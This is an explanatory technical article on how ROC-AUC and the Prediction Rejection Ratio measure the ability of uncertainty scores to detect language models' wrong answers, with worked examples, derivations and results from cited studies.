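# ROC-AUC and the Prediction Rejection Ratio as measures of how well uncertainty scores detect wrong answers

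## What does an error detector do, and what has to be measured?

Researchers use the area under the ROC curve (ROC-AUC) and the Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR) to judge error detectors for large language models. An error detector is any method that gives each of a model's answers an uncertainty score, ideally high for wrong answers and low for right ones. Detectors are useful because a language model states a false date as fluently as a true one, which makes errors hard to spot from the text alone. ROC-AUC and PRR both measure how well the scores separate wrong answers from right ones, but the best detector by one measure may not be the best by the other, even on the same answers.

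In a typical test, described in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, answer 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with reference answers. They computed uncertainty scores for the answers with 19 different methods. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each answer with the reference answers and gave it a correctness label, right or wrong. Each method's ROC-AUC and PRR can be calculated from just its scores and these labels.

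"Right or wrong" is too coarse a label for a translation or a summary. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a graded quality score, such as the rating that the program COMET gives a translation.

### Where the scores come from

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to each, so the uncertainty score that takes the least compute is calculated directly from those probabilities. The simplest version is one minus the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the answer. Long answers get high uncertainty scores from this formula just because they are long, so many researchers average over the tokens instead.

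An uncertainty score can also be based on how much several sampled answers to the same question agree. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (Del, Kängsepp and colleagues, 2026) uses the share of samples that match the majority answer. A refinement called semantic entropy first groups the samples by meaning, so that two phrasings of the same answer don't count as disagreement.

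We can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number along with its answer, and use one minus that number as the uncertainty score. This works on any model, including those that return only text. However, the stated numbers cluster near the top of the scale. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) pooled stated confidence with confidence from token probabilities and found that 86% of the values were above 0.8.

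Probes are small classifiers that learn from labelled examples to predict errors from a model's internal activations. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained probes on activations recorded after the model had read the question but before it wrote any tokens. The probes were better than the model's stated confidence at predicting whether the answer would be right. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, used 30 where a maths problem needed the 7 days of a week, then rated its confidence 5 out of 5. The probe gave that solution an error score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a correct one. One pair of examples is weak evidence, and probes trained on maths in the same study did barely better than chance on commonsense questions (a ROC-AUC of 0.54 to 0.55, where 0.5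 is chance and 1 is a perfect sort).

How much a probe adds to simpler signals is a separate question. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) adds a probe to a strong baseline built from the text of the question and answer, token scores, agreement and stated confidence. When two models had to recall cybersecurity identifiers, the probe raised ROC-AUC by 0.0016 for one and 0.0040 for the other. On multiple-choice questions, it raised ROC-AUC by 0.0289 and 0.0596. For one of the models, the identity of the identifier alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.9826 on the recall task, which left little room for improvement, so the small gains there do not mean that the probe was weak.

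A name like "token probability" can also refer to more than one detector. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answers and labels fixed and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its probability. Averaged over 20 combinations of model and dataset, the score's ROC-AUC was 0.568 when that text was a bare question and 0.757 when it was the prompt that had originally produced the answer.

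### Flagging and rejecting

People use uncertainty scores either to flag suspicious answers for a reader to check, or to reject the most uncertain answers and pass those questions to someone else. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues have the second use in mind. In their setting, a language model grades students' work, its confident verdicts go through automatically, and a human reviews the rest. Answering only some of the questions is called selective prediction. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970 on the trade-off between making errors and declining to answer.

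Either use needs a threshold. The system lets an answer through if its uncertainty score is at or below the threshold and stops it otherwise. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 answers are wrong. The error rate, the share of answers that are wrong before any rejection, is 30%. If 200 answers score above the threshold, the rejection rate is 20% and the coverage, the share of answers that the system keeps, is 80%. If 120 of the 200 rejected answers are wrong, then 180 of the 800 kept answers are wrong, or 22.5%. Rejecting 200 answers at random would remove about 60 wrong ones and leave the share of wrong answers at about 30%.

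Someone using the same detector for flagging would say that the same threshold catches 120 of the 300 errors (40%) and raises a false alarm on 80 of the 700 right answers (about 11%).

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two common ways to choose the threshold. The first is to cap the error rate among the kept answers and keep as many answers as the cap allows. The second is to fix the coverage and minimize the errors. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) used the first approach with an image classifier that was wrong on about 6.5% of its pictures. With a target error rate of 1%, the method kept 78.6% of the test pictures, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those.

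A better score can make a large difference. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares a score from token likelihoods with one from the model checking its own answer. For Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, self-checking cut the share of errors at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. The difference looks much larger with errors capped at 10%, where the model could answer 0.9% of the questions using the likelihood score and 46.3% using the self-check. The gain was much smaller on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and another token-based score beat the self-check there.

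### Ranking, calibration and accuracy

Ranking, calibration and accuracy are largely separate properties, though they are easy to confuse. Uncertainty scores rank answers well if wrong answers have higher scores than right ones. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that, for example, 80% of the answers to which it attaches 80% confidence are right. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, and it doesn't depend on the uncertainty scores.

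Take ten answers, seven right and three wrong, and two detectors.

| Detector | Uncertainty of the 7 right answers | Uncertainty of the 3 wrong answers | Ranking | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 0.04 | 0.05 | Perfect | Bad: about 96% confidence, 70% right |
| Constant | 0.30 | 0.30 | None | Perfect: 70% confidence, 70% right |

The answers to which the overconfident detector assigns 95% confidence are all wrong, so its confidence values are useless as probabilities. Yet a threshold of 0.045 on its uncertainty score separates every error from every right answer. The constant detector, an illustration from Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish errors from right answers.

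Milder versions occur in real data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, tested an image classifier whose average confidence on its wrong answers was 80%. Its confidence on right answers was usually even higher, so its ROC-AUC was 0.93. In Kim and Kang's experiment, the better calibrated of two scores was worse at ranking the same answers. They measured calibration by expected calibration error (ECE), which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and the share that is right, so lower is better. Token probability after a bare question had an ECE of 0.309, against 0.433 for stated confidence. Stated confidence was much better at ranking, with 0.702 against 0.568.

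Researchers disagree about whether ranking or calibration matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense call ranking "less useful for deployment", because a model that inflates all its confidences by the same amount keeps its ROC-AUC. This objection is surely right when a person reads "90% sure" on a screen and acts on it. It matters much less for a system that sends the most uncertain fifth of its answers to a human, because only the order of the scores determines which answers are sent. Geifman and El-Yaniv likewise argue that a score used for selective prediction has to rank coherently but need not be a true probability. Del and colleagues chose ROC-AUC because stated confidence is often on the wrong scale and agreement among a handful of samples can take only a few values, so neither is naturally a probability.

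Bad calibration is also easier to repair than bad ranking. Vashurin and colleagues fit a rising curve to held-out answers of known quality, then use it to turn raw scores into estimates of quality without changing their order. Because the order stays the same, a detector that ranks wrong answers below right ones will still do so after the repair. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) notes that ROC-AUC does not change under any such rescaling.

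The share of errors among kept answers depends on the quality of the model as well as the quality of the detector. A model that is wrong on 27.1% of its questions would match Qwen-7B's figure at 80% coverage even if its detector rejected answers at random. Some methods also change the answers they score. Sampling for agreement, for example, usually replaces the model's single answer with the majority answer. In the grading study by Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues, larger models graded chemistry answers with 75.4% accuracy under majority voting and 74.2% when they gave one verdict with a stated confidence, so the two detectors had slightly different sets of errors to find. Kim and Kang avoid this problem by scoring one fixed set of answers throughout.

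### One number for every threshold

Grading a detector by how often it is right at a chosen threshold is misleading when wrong answers are rare, as Hendrycks and Gimpel explain. Their image classifier for the CIFAR-10 dataset was wrong on about 5% of pictures, so a detector that never flags anything would be right about 95% of the time. Counting caught errors and false alarms separately avoids this problem, but both counts depend on the threshold. The right threshold depends on how many false alarms are acceptable to catch one more error, which differs between a hospital and a quiz app.

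A threshold chosen on one dataset can also work poorly on another. Bakman and colleagues used 500 calibration questions to choose thresholds that would catch a target share of the errors, then measured the share caught on the 1,000 TriviaQA questions. One of their detectors, P(True), asks the model whether its own answer is true and uses the probability of "True" as the score. It missed its target by 3.5 percentage points on average when the calibration questions also came from TriviaQA, and by 25.5 points when they came from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The result of comparing detectors at one threshold can therefore depend as much on how the threshold was chosen as on the scores.

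Researchers therefore want one number that measures the whole ordering. Bakman and colleagues name ROC-AUC and PRR as the usual choices. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, while PRR is a detector's gain over random rejection divided by the gain of a perfect detector. ROC-AUC fits flagging and PRR fits rejecting. Accordingly, *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (Khallaf and Sharoff, 2026) lists ROC-AUC under "discrimination" and puts measures based on rejection under a separate heading. In one benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues use PRR for whole answers, translations and summaries, and ROC-AUC for single claims in model-written biographies.

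ROC-AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, so an uncertainty score with a higher ROC-AUC can still do worse at the threshold somebody needs. Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues compared two scores on SciEntsBank, a set of short science answers. For the larger models, token probability had a slightly higher average ROC-AUC (0.657) than stated confidence (0.639). But a school that tolerates errors in 10% of automatic grades could have automated 31.0% of the grading with stated confidence, and only 19.8% with token probability.

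## What does ROC-AUC say about an error detector?

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows how a detector performs at every threshold, and ROC-AUC is the area under it. To draw the curve, we sort the answers from most to least uncertain and lower the threshold past them one at a time. At each threshold, we plot the share of errors caught against the share of right answers flagged by mistake.

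Take five answers with uncertainty scores of 0.9 (wrong), 0.7 (right), 0.6 (wrong), 0.3 (right) and 0.1 (right).

| Threshold | Newly flagged answer | Share of right answers flagged (horizontal) | Share of errors caught (vertical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.9, wrong | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0.65 | 0.7, right | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.50 | 0.6, wrong | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.20 | 0.3, right | 2/3 | 1 |
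| 0.05 | 0.1, right | 1 | 1 |

The curve rises by 1/2 at each of the two wrong answers and moves right by 1/3 at each of the three correct ones. The area under it is made up of two rectangles, one 1/3 wide and 1/2 high and the other 2/3 wide and 1 high, so the ROC-AUC is 5/6, or about 0.833.

A perfect detector's curve goes straight up and then straight across, so its area is 1. If the scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve stays near the diagonal and the area is about 0.5. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) also describes the Gini coefficient, 2A − 1, where A is the ROC-AUC. This rescales the area so that chance is 0 and perfection is still 1. The Gini coefficient for the five answers is 0.667.

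### Counting pairs

We can also compute ROC-AUC without drawing the curve, by pairing every wrong answer with every right one. A pair is in order if the wrong answer has the higher uncertainty score.

A = (pairs in order + ½ × tied pairs) / (number of wrong answers × number of right answers)

The five answers make 2 × 3 = 6 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Only one pair is out of order, the right answer at 0.7 and the wrong one at 0.6, so A is again 5/6.

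Measuring the area under the ROC curve and counting correctly ordered pairs give the same result because the curve moves sideways only at right answers. Its height there is the share of wrong answers that have higher scores than that right answer. Averaging these heights over all the right answers gives the area under the curve, which is also the share of pairs in which the wrong answer has the higher score.

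Ties count half because neither order is correct. If the right answer at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, it would tie with a wrong answer, and the area would be 1 or 0.833 depending on which of the two a sorting program listed first. Hand solves this by drawing one diagonal segment across the tie, which gives 0.917, the same as counting 5.5 pairs out of 6.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, note that ROC-AUC also measures how far a ranking is from the best one. Each out-of-order pair adds one swap of neighbouring answers to that distance, and the five-answer ranking is one swap from perfect.

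The pairwise interpretation is easy to understand, but it doesn't describe how people use a detector. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021), in *Notes on the H-measure of classifier performance*, object that cases rarely arrive in pairs with one known to come from each class, which here would mean one right and one wrong answer. The interpretation still correctly describes how well the scores order the answers, which is all that ROC-AUC measures.

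A ROC-AUC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to get lower uncertainty scores than right ones. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) reworded each question five times and measured how much the meaning of a model's answers varied. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, this score had a ROC-AUC of 0.761 on TriviaQA but 0.334 on the school maths problems of GSM8K. A random wrong maths answer was therefore more uncertain than a random right one only about a third of the time. Mislabelled answers may partly explain the low maths figure, because an answer counted as right if enough of its wording matched the reference, which is a crude test for maths. Reversing the scores would raise the maths figure to 0.666 but lower the trivia figure to 0.239, so it is useful only when the kind of question is known in advance.

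A detector's ROC-AUC can fall below 0.5 when a model confidently repeats wrong answers. *A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (Lawal, Oli and colleagues, 2026) tested nine detectors on models that answer questions about pictures of the gut. The model Lingshu-32B answered "Colon" in 8 of 10 samples when shown the cecum, the pouch where the large intestine begins. A detector that looks for contradictions between samples gave this error an uncertainty of only 0.105 on a scale from 0 to 1. The detector's ROC-AUC across all of Lingshu-32B's answers was 0.428.

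### Rescaled scores and changed error rates

The pairwise formula depends only on which of two scores is higher, so order-preserving rescalings leave ROC-AUC unchanged. For example, squaring the five scores gives 0.81, 0.49, 0.36, 0.09 and 0.01, and five of the six pairs are still in order. Likewise, one minus the probability of an answer and the negative logarithm of that probability give the same ROC-AUC.

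The same rescaling has to apply to every answer, though. Averaging log-probabilities over the tokens divides each answer's total by that answer's length, which can change the order of the answers and therefore the ROC-AUC. Rounding can also change the ROC-AUC by creating ties.

ROC-AUC also stays the same when the error rate changes, as long as the distribution of scores within the right answers and within the wrong answers doesn't change. If we replace each of the three right answers with ten copies of itself, we have 2 wrong answers and 30 right ones, so the error rate falls from 40% to 6.25%. Of the 60 pairs, 50 are in order, so A is still 0.833. Real models seldom meet the condition exactly, because a more accurate model tends to make different errors, not just fewer of the same ones.

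Unlike ROC-AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve changes with the error rate. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of errors caught. A common way to compute the area is to average the precision at each point where the threshold passes an error. In the original five answers, precision is 1 at the first error and 2/3 at the second. With the copies, ten right answers are ranked between the two errors, and precision at the second falls to 2/12.

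| | Five answers | Ten copies of each right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 40% | 6.25% |
| ROC-AUC | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Precision-recall area | 0.833 | 0.583 |

(The two areas match in the first column by coincidence.)

This difference matters to anyone who has to read the flagged answers. Catching both errors means flagging a third of the right answers in either case, so the ROC curve has the same point for both. But that third is one false alarm with the original answers and ten with the copies.

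However, precision-recall areas are hard to compare between models, because a random ordering has an area about equal to the model's error rate. MedGemma-4B was wrong on 76.5% of the questions. RadFlag, another detector that Lawal and colleagues tested, had a precision-recall area of 0.731 on that model, which is worse than guessing, and its ROC-AUC was 0.370. Lingshu-32B was wrong on 44.1% of the questions. A token-based score called MaxEnt had a lower precision-recall area on that model, 0.620, but it did better than guessing, and its ROC-AUC was 0.747. Lawal and colleagues chose ROC-AUC as their main measure partly for this reason.

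### What the area leaves out

ROC-AUC doesn't depend on the error rate, so it doesn't measure the model's accuracy. In the copying example, it is 0.833 at error rates of both 40% and 6.25%. Traub and colleagues consider this a flaw in a measure of the whole system, because a system can avoid undetected errors either by making fewer errors or by catching more of them. They want a measure that improves when either of these improves and the other stays fixed. That requirement is reasonable for choosing a complete system, but it matters less when all the detectors score one fixed set of answers, because accuracy is then the same for all of them.

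ROC-AUC also ignores how serious each error is. It weights every pair equally, so a wrong drug dose ranked below a right answer lowers ROC-AUC by exactly as much as a wrong film title in the same place. It also doesn't account for how bad a missed error is compared with a false alarm.

ROC-AUC also does not show where in the ranking the misplaced errors are. The two detectors below each rank five answers, again two wrong and three right, from most to least uncertain.

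| Detector | Order of answers | Pairs in order | Errors caught by flagging 1 | Errors caught by flagging 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | wrong, right, right, wrong, right | 4 of 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 4 of 6 | 0 | 2 |

Detectors P and Q both have a ROC-AUC of 0.667, but their ROC curves cross, so neither is better at every threshold. P is better for a reader with time to check one answer, and Q is better for a reader with time to check three.

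ROC curves often cross. Hand explains that people mostly compare classifiers that perform about equally well, and one of two similar curves is unlikely to lie above the other everywhere. He cites a 1998 comparison by Provost and colleagues in which a single classifier was best at all thresholds on only one of ten datasets. When curves cross, the classifier with the larger area under its curve can be worse at almost all the thresholds that somebody will use.

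The endoscopy benchmark has a likely case of this. MaxEnt scores an answer by the highest uncertainty at any token, and AvgEnt uses the average over tokens. On Lingshu-32B, their ROC-AUCs were nearly identical, at 0.747 and 0.746, but their precision-recall areas were 0.620 and 0.748. The answers and labels were the same, so the error rate can't explain the gap. Precision-recall area depends heavily on the top of the ranking, and MaxEnt probably put more right answers there than AvgEnt did.

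One response is to compute the area under only part of the curve, such as the part with few false alarms, but someone must decide in advance which part matters.

### Graded errors

ROC-AUC requires each answer to be labelled right or wrong, because it compares the uncertainty scores of those two groups. A translation with a quality score of 0.7 belongs to neither group until someone picks a cut-off, and the choice of cut-off can change the ROC-AUC.

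A concordance measure, or C-index, avoids the cut-off by comparing every pair of answers whose errors differ in size. A pair is in order if the answer with the larger error also has the higher uncertainty. Suppose the five answers from the start of the section are grades that a model gave to students' work. The wrong grade with uncertainty 0.9 is off by one point, and the wrong grade with uncertainty 0.6 is off by three. The six earlier pairs remain, and five of them are in order. The two wrong grades form a seventh pair, which is out of order because the larger error has the lower uncertainty. The C-index is therefore 5/7, or 0.714. If all errors are the same size, the C-index uses the same pairs as ROC-AUC and equals it.

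In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026) used both ROC-AUC and the Prediction Rejection Ratio in a benchmark of automatic grading. They had 14 language models grade students' answers to 14 questions, five times per answer, on scales of 0–3 or 0–4, and computed 14 uncertainty scores from how much the repeated grades varied. They ranked these uncertainty scores from best to worst for each combination of model, question and prompt, then averaged the ranks.

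| Uncertainty score | Average rank by ROC-AUC | Average rank by C-index |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the five grades | 4.71 | 5.44 |
| Share of grades that differ from the most common one | 4.82 | 5.50 |
| Word overlap between explanations, averaged over pairs | 6.97 | 6.69 |
| Logical agreement between explanations, averaged over pairs | 7.66 | 7.74 |
| Word overlap between explanations, largest distance | 8.00 | 7.40 |

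The scores based on the grades themselves rank highest by both ROC-AUC and C-index, but the order below them changes. Averaged logical agreement ranks above the largest distance in word overlap by ROC-AUC and below it by C-index. This is evidence that graded errors can change a ranking, but not that they change it by much, because average ranks don't show how large the differences in performance were.

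The C-index doesn't use all the information in a graded error either, because it depends on which of two errors is larger but not on how much larger. Deciding which is larger can be difficult, because each error is usually calculated by subtracting one grade from another. Li and colleagues warn that the distances between grades are not comparable, so the step from 0 to 1 may not equal the step from 2 to 3.

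### Hand's objection

Hand's main criticism of ROC-AUC is about the relative harm of missed errors and false alarms, which determines the best threshold for flagging an answer. If a missed error is nine times as harmful as a false alarm, it is best to flag any answer with more than a 10% chance of being wrong. If the two are equally harmful, the threshold rises to 50%.

People often don't know the ratio when they evaluate a detector. They can instead decide how likely they think each ratio is, find the lowest loss the detector can achieve at each one, and average those losses with the likelihoods as weights. Hand showed that one particular set of weights turns this average into

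average loss = 2e(1 − e)(1 − A),

where e is the error rate. (The derivation assumes a smooth ROC curve that never bends the wrong way.) This looks like a good argument for ROC-AUC, since a higher A means a lower loss.

The formula holds only if the best thresholds are distributed in the same way as the detector's scores, so the weights differ between detectors. Suppose one detector gives most answers about a 10% chance of being wrong, and another gives most of them about 50%. Using ROC-AUC would then mean evaluating the first mainly as if a missed error were nine times as harmful as a false alarm, and the second mainly as if the two were equally harmful. This is a problem because the harm done by a missed error doesn't depend on which detector missed it. Hand compares using ROC-AUC in this way to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller without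 converting the units.

Hand proposed the H measure as a replacement. It uses the same weights for every detector, highest at equal costs and falling to zero at the extremes. He admits that this default is partly arbitrary and recommends that people who know more about their costs use their own weights.

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, replied that the problem comes from assuming everybody uses the best threshold for their costs. They consider this assumption too optimistic because the best threshold on one dataset may not be the best on another. Bakman and colleagues' results from applying thresholds chosen on maths questions to trivia support this objection.

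Flach and colleagues instead use the score of a randomly chosen answer as the threshold, whatever the costs are. The average loss is again linear in A, but the weights on the costs are now the same for every detector.

In the five-answer example, averaging the share of errors missed and the share of right answers flagged at each of the six thresholds in the first table gives 0.5, 0.25, 0.417, 0.167, 0.333 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.361. A perfect ordering of the same answers would give a mean of 0.292. It can't reach zero because most of the thresholds would still miss errors or flag right answers. The calculation uses only the order of the answers, so the spread of the scores makes no difference.

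Flach and colleagues also note that the pairwise reading was never in question, since it doesn't involve costs at all.

Which model is better can depend on how people set thresholds. *A Unified View of Performance Metrics* (Hernández-Orallo, Flach and Ferri, 2012) compared two classifiers on one dataset, treating all cost ratios as equally likely. The table gives the expected loss, so lower is better.

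| Way of setting the threshold | Naive Bayes (ROC-AUC 0.791) | Decision tree (ROC-AUC 0.671) |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0.5 | 0.510 | 0.375 |
| A probability that depends on the costs | 0.328 | 0.231 |
| A share of cases to flag that depends on the costs | 0.188 | 0.248 |

The naive Bayes model ranks better, but its scores are worse as probabilities. It therefore performs better only if the user flags a chosen share of cases, because that uses only the ranking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues conclude that ROC-AUC is the right measure for thresholds set this way, provided that all costs are equally likely.

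Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013), in *When is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve an appropriate...*, accept part of this. They agree that ROC-AUC is coherent for screening, where a fixed share of cases goes on to closer inspection. They still object that ROC-AUC weights every share equally, as if a clinic were equally likely to call back hardly anyone or almost everyone.

Hand's 2009 paper gives a formula for the average share of errors caught if the share of answers flagged is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average is e/2 + (1 − e)A, where e is the error rate and A is the ROC-AUC. For the five answers, that is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.833 = 0.7.

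The objection that ROC-AUC is incoherent matters less than it sounds for ranking a language model's answers. A system that sends the most uncertain fifth of its answers to a human is screening, because it selects a fixed share of answers. Many uncertainty scores, such as semantic entropy, aren't probabilities, so nobody can set their thresholds directly from costs. The objection does apply to a system that turns its scores into probabilities and flags every answer with, for example, more than a 10% chance of being wrong. But a team that knows its costs well enough to set that threshold can calculate its expected loss directly and doesn't need ROC-AUC.

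The complaint about equal weights is harder to dismiss. Few people would pay for a language model and then have humans check most of its answers. A team that can check only 5% to 20% of the answers but chooses its detector by ROC-AUC is using an average that puts half its weight on flagging more than 50%.

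## What does the Prediction Rejection Ratio say?

The Prediction Rejection Ratio (PRR) measures how much we gain by rejecting the most uncertain answers instead of rejecting answers at random. Researchers use the name for two different calculations. In the original, replacement PRR, we replace each rejected answer with a correct one and score the whole set. In retained-answer PRR, now common for language models, we drop the rejected answers and score only the rest. If every answer is either right or wrong, replacement PRR is ROC-AUC on another scale, so reporting both is redundant, but retained-answer PRR is a different measure.

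### Replacing rejected answers

Malinin and Gales describe the original calculation in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), crediting it to a 2017 paper on assessing spoken language and to Malinin's 2019 doctoral thesis. We sort the answers from most to least uncertain and replace them one at a time with correct ones, as if handing each question to a person who always gets it right. The rejection curve plots the error rate of the whole set against the share of answers replaced.

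The five answers from the ROC-AUC example, from most to least uncertain, are wrong, right, wrong, right and right.

| Answers replaced | Error rate, detector | Error rate, random (expected) | Error rate, perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area under the curve | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.08 |

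Replacing a fifth of the answers at random removes a fifth of the errors on average, so the random curve is a straight line down to zero. A perfect detector's curve reaches zero as soon as the share of answers replaced equals the error rate, which is 40% here. PRR compares the three areas:

PRR = (random area − detector area) / (random area − perfect area)

For the five answers, the ratio is 0.08/0.12, or 0.667. The detector improves on random rejection by two thirds as much as a perfect detector would.

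A PRR of 1 means every wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than every right one, and 0 means the detector does no better than random. Negative values mean the detector tends to reject right answers first, and a completely reversed ranking has a PRR of −1. When Malinin and Gales tested ensembles of ten translation models on English–German medical text, one score based on disagreement among the models had a PRR of −0.021.

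In practice, the person or model that takes over the rejected questions also makes mistakes. In *ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii et al., 2026), a small language model passes its uncertain decisions to a larger one. One of the larger models, GPT-5.2, completed only 78.3% of the household tasks in a text-based simulation when it worked alone. Such mistakes don't change PRR if the substitute is wrong equally often on all questions, because they then raise all three curves by the same amount at each rejection rate, and the areas between the curves stay the same. This no longer holds if the substitute tends to get the same questions wrong as the first model, which is likely when both are language models.

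### Why replacement PRR equals 2A − 1

The Prediction Rejection Ratio of 0.667 equals the Gini coefficient of the five answers, 2A − 1, where A is their ROC-AUC of 0.833. The two measures are equal for any list of right and wrong answers, as long as the rejection curve covers the full range from 0 to 100%.

To prove it, we first write PRR in terms of p, the average position of the wrong answers, measured from the most uncertain end as a fraction of the list's length. We place each answer at the middle of its slot, so the five answers are at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The wrong ones are at 0.1 and 0.5, so p is 0.3.

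Among n answers, each wrong answer adds 1/n to the error rate until we replace it, so it adds 1/n times its position to the area under the curve. (Joining the points with straight lines has the same effect as replacing each answer at the middle of its slot.) There are en wrong answers, where e is the error rate, so the total area is ep, where p is the average position of the wrong answers. For the five answers, that is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, as in the table.

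Random rejection puts the wrong answers at an average position of 1/2, so its area is e/2. A perfect detector puts them all in the first e of the list, at an average position of e/2, so its area is e²/2. Therefore

PRR = (e/2 − ep) / (e/2 − e²/2) = (1 − 2p) / (1 − e).

Next, we write p in terms of A. The position of a wrong answer depends on how many answers are ahead of it.

- Wrong answers take up a fraction e of the list. On average, half of that fraction is ahead of the middle of a wrong answer's slot, which contributes e/2.
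- Right answers take up the remaining 1 − e. A random right answer is ahead of a random wrong one with probability 1 − A, so right answers contribute (1 − e)(1 − A).

Adding these gives

p = e/2 + (1 − e)(1 − A).

For the five answers, this is 0.2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3, as before. It follows that 1 − 2p = (1 − e)(2A − 1). Dividing by 1 − e leaves

PRR = 2A − 1.

Tied scores don't affect the result if every answer in a tied group gets the group's average position, because ROC-AUC counts ties as half.

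The average share of errors caught in Hand's formula for ROC-AUC equals 1 − p, where p is the average position. The complaint that ROC-AUC gives too much weight to checking most of the answers therefore applies equally to replacement PRR.

Credit analysts use the same quantity, which they call the accuracy ratio, to evaluate models that predict which borrowers will default. They plot the share of defaulters caught against the share of borrowers flagged, then divide the model's gain over random flagging by a perfect model's gain. The replacement curve is this curve turned upside down and multiplied by the error rate, and the error rate cancels in the ratio.

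Replacement PRR and ROC-AUC therefore always rank detectors in the same order on a given set of right-or-wrong labels. A replacement PRR of 0.5 corresponds to a ROC-AUC of 0.75. Malinin and Gales consider PRR's independence from accuracy an advantage, but replacement PRR is only as independent of accuracy as ROC-AUC is.

### Errors of different sizes

PRR is popular for translation and summarization mainly because it works with graded quality scores. ROC-AUC needs a quality threshold for such tasks, and Vashurin and colleagues object that researchers have chosen these thresholds quite arbitrarily, so results from different papers aren't comparable. Correlating uncertainty with quality avoids the threshold, but they think a correlation doesn't show how much a detector would improve quality. A rejection curve needs no threshold, and its height is the average quality or error that a user would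 get.

With graded errors, replacement PRR is no longer tied to ROC-AUC. The area under the replacement curve becomes the average of each answer's error multiplied by its position in the list. Random rejection gives the average error multiplied by the average position, 1/2. The difference between an average product and a product of averages is a covariance, so

PRR = cov(error, uncertainty rank) / cov(error, error rank).

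Both ranks run from 0 to 1, and the most uncertain answer and the largest error rank highest. The numerator measures how strongly large errors go with high uncertainty. The denominator is the largest value the numerator could have with these errors. Statisticians call this ratio the Gini correlation, and it reduces to 2A − 1 if every error is 0 or 1.

In the graded version of the five answers, the wrong grade with uncertainty 0.9 is off by one point and the wrong grade with uncertainty 0.6 is off by three. The covariance of error with uncertainty rank is 0.08 and with its own rank is 0.28, and PRR is their ratio, 0.286. If the two wrong grades swap uncertainties, PRR rises to 0.857. ROC-AUC is 0.833 in both cases because it doesn't depend on the size of the errors.

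Unlike the C-index, PRR also depends on how much larger one error is than another. If the larger error were two points instead of three, the C-index would stay at 0.714, but PRR would rise from 0.286 to 0.4. This is an advantage only if the error sizes are meaningful. PRR treats a three-point error as exactly three times as bad as a one-point error, which is a strong assumption for grades and perhaps a stronger one for scores from a program that rates translations. Stretching or shifting the whole quality scale doesn't change PRR, but a nonlinear transformation of the scale can.

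The random curve is straight only if the error of the whole set is the average of the individual errors. BLEU, which measures how much a translation's wording overlaps with a reference translation, is normally calculated over a whole collection. Malinin and Gales therefore calculated it for each sentence and averaged the results.

### A small gain and a large one

Malinin and Gales tested their uncertainty scores on translation and speech recognition. For speech recognition, they measured errors by word error rate, the number of word mistakes divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. They compared scores based on the probability of the words the models output with scores based on entropy, which measures how widely the models spread probability over all possible words at each point.

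| Test set | PRR, probability of the words written | PRR, entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Read books, clean recordings | 65.9% | 61.2% |
| Read books, harder recordings | 71.7% | 68.8% |
| Meetings (AMI) | 66.8% | 57.2% |
| English–German translation | 45.8% | 28.1% |
| English–French translation | 39.0% | 25.9% |
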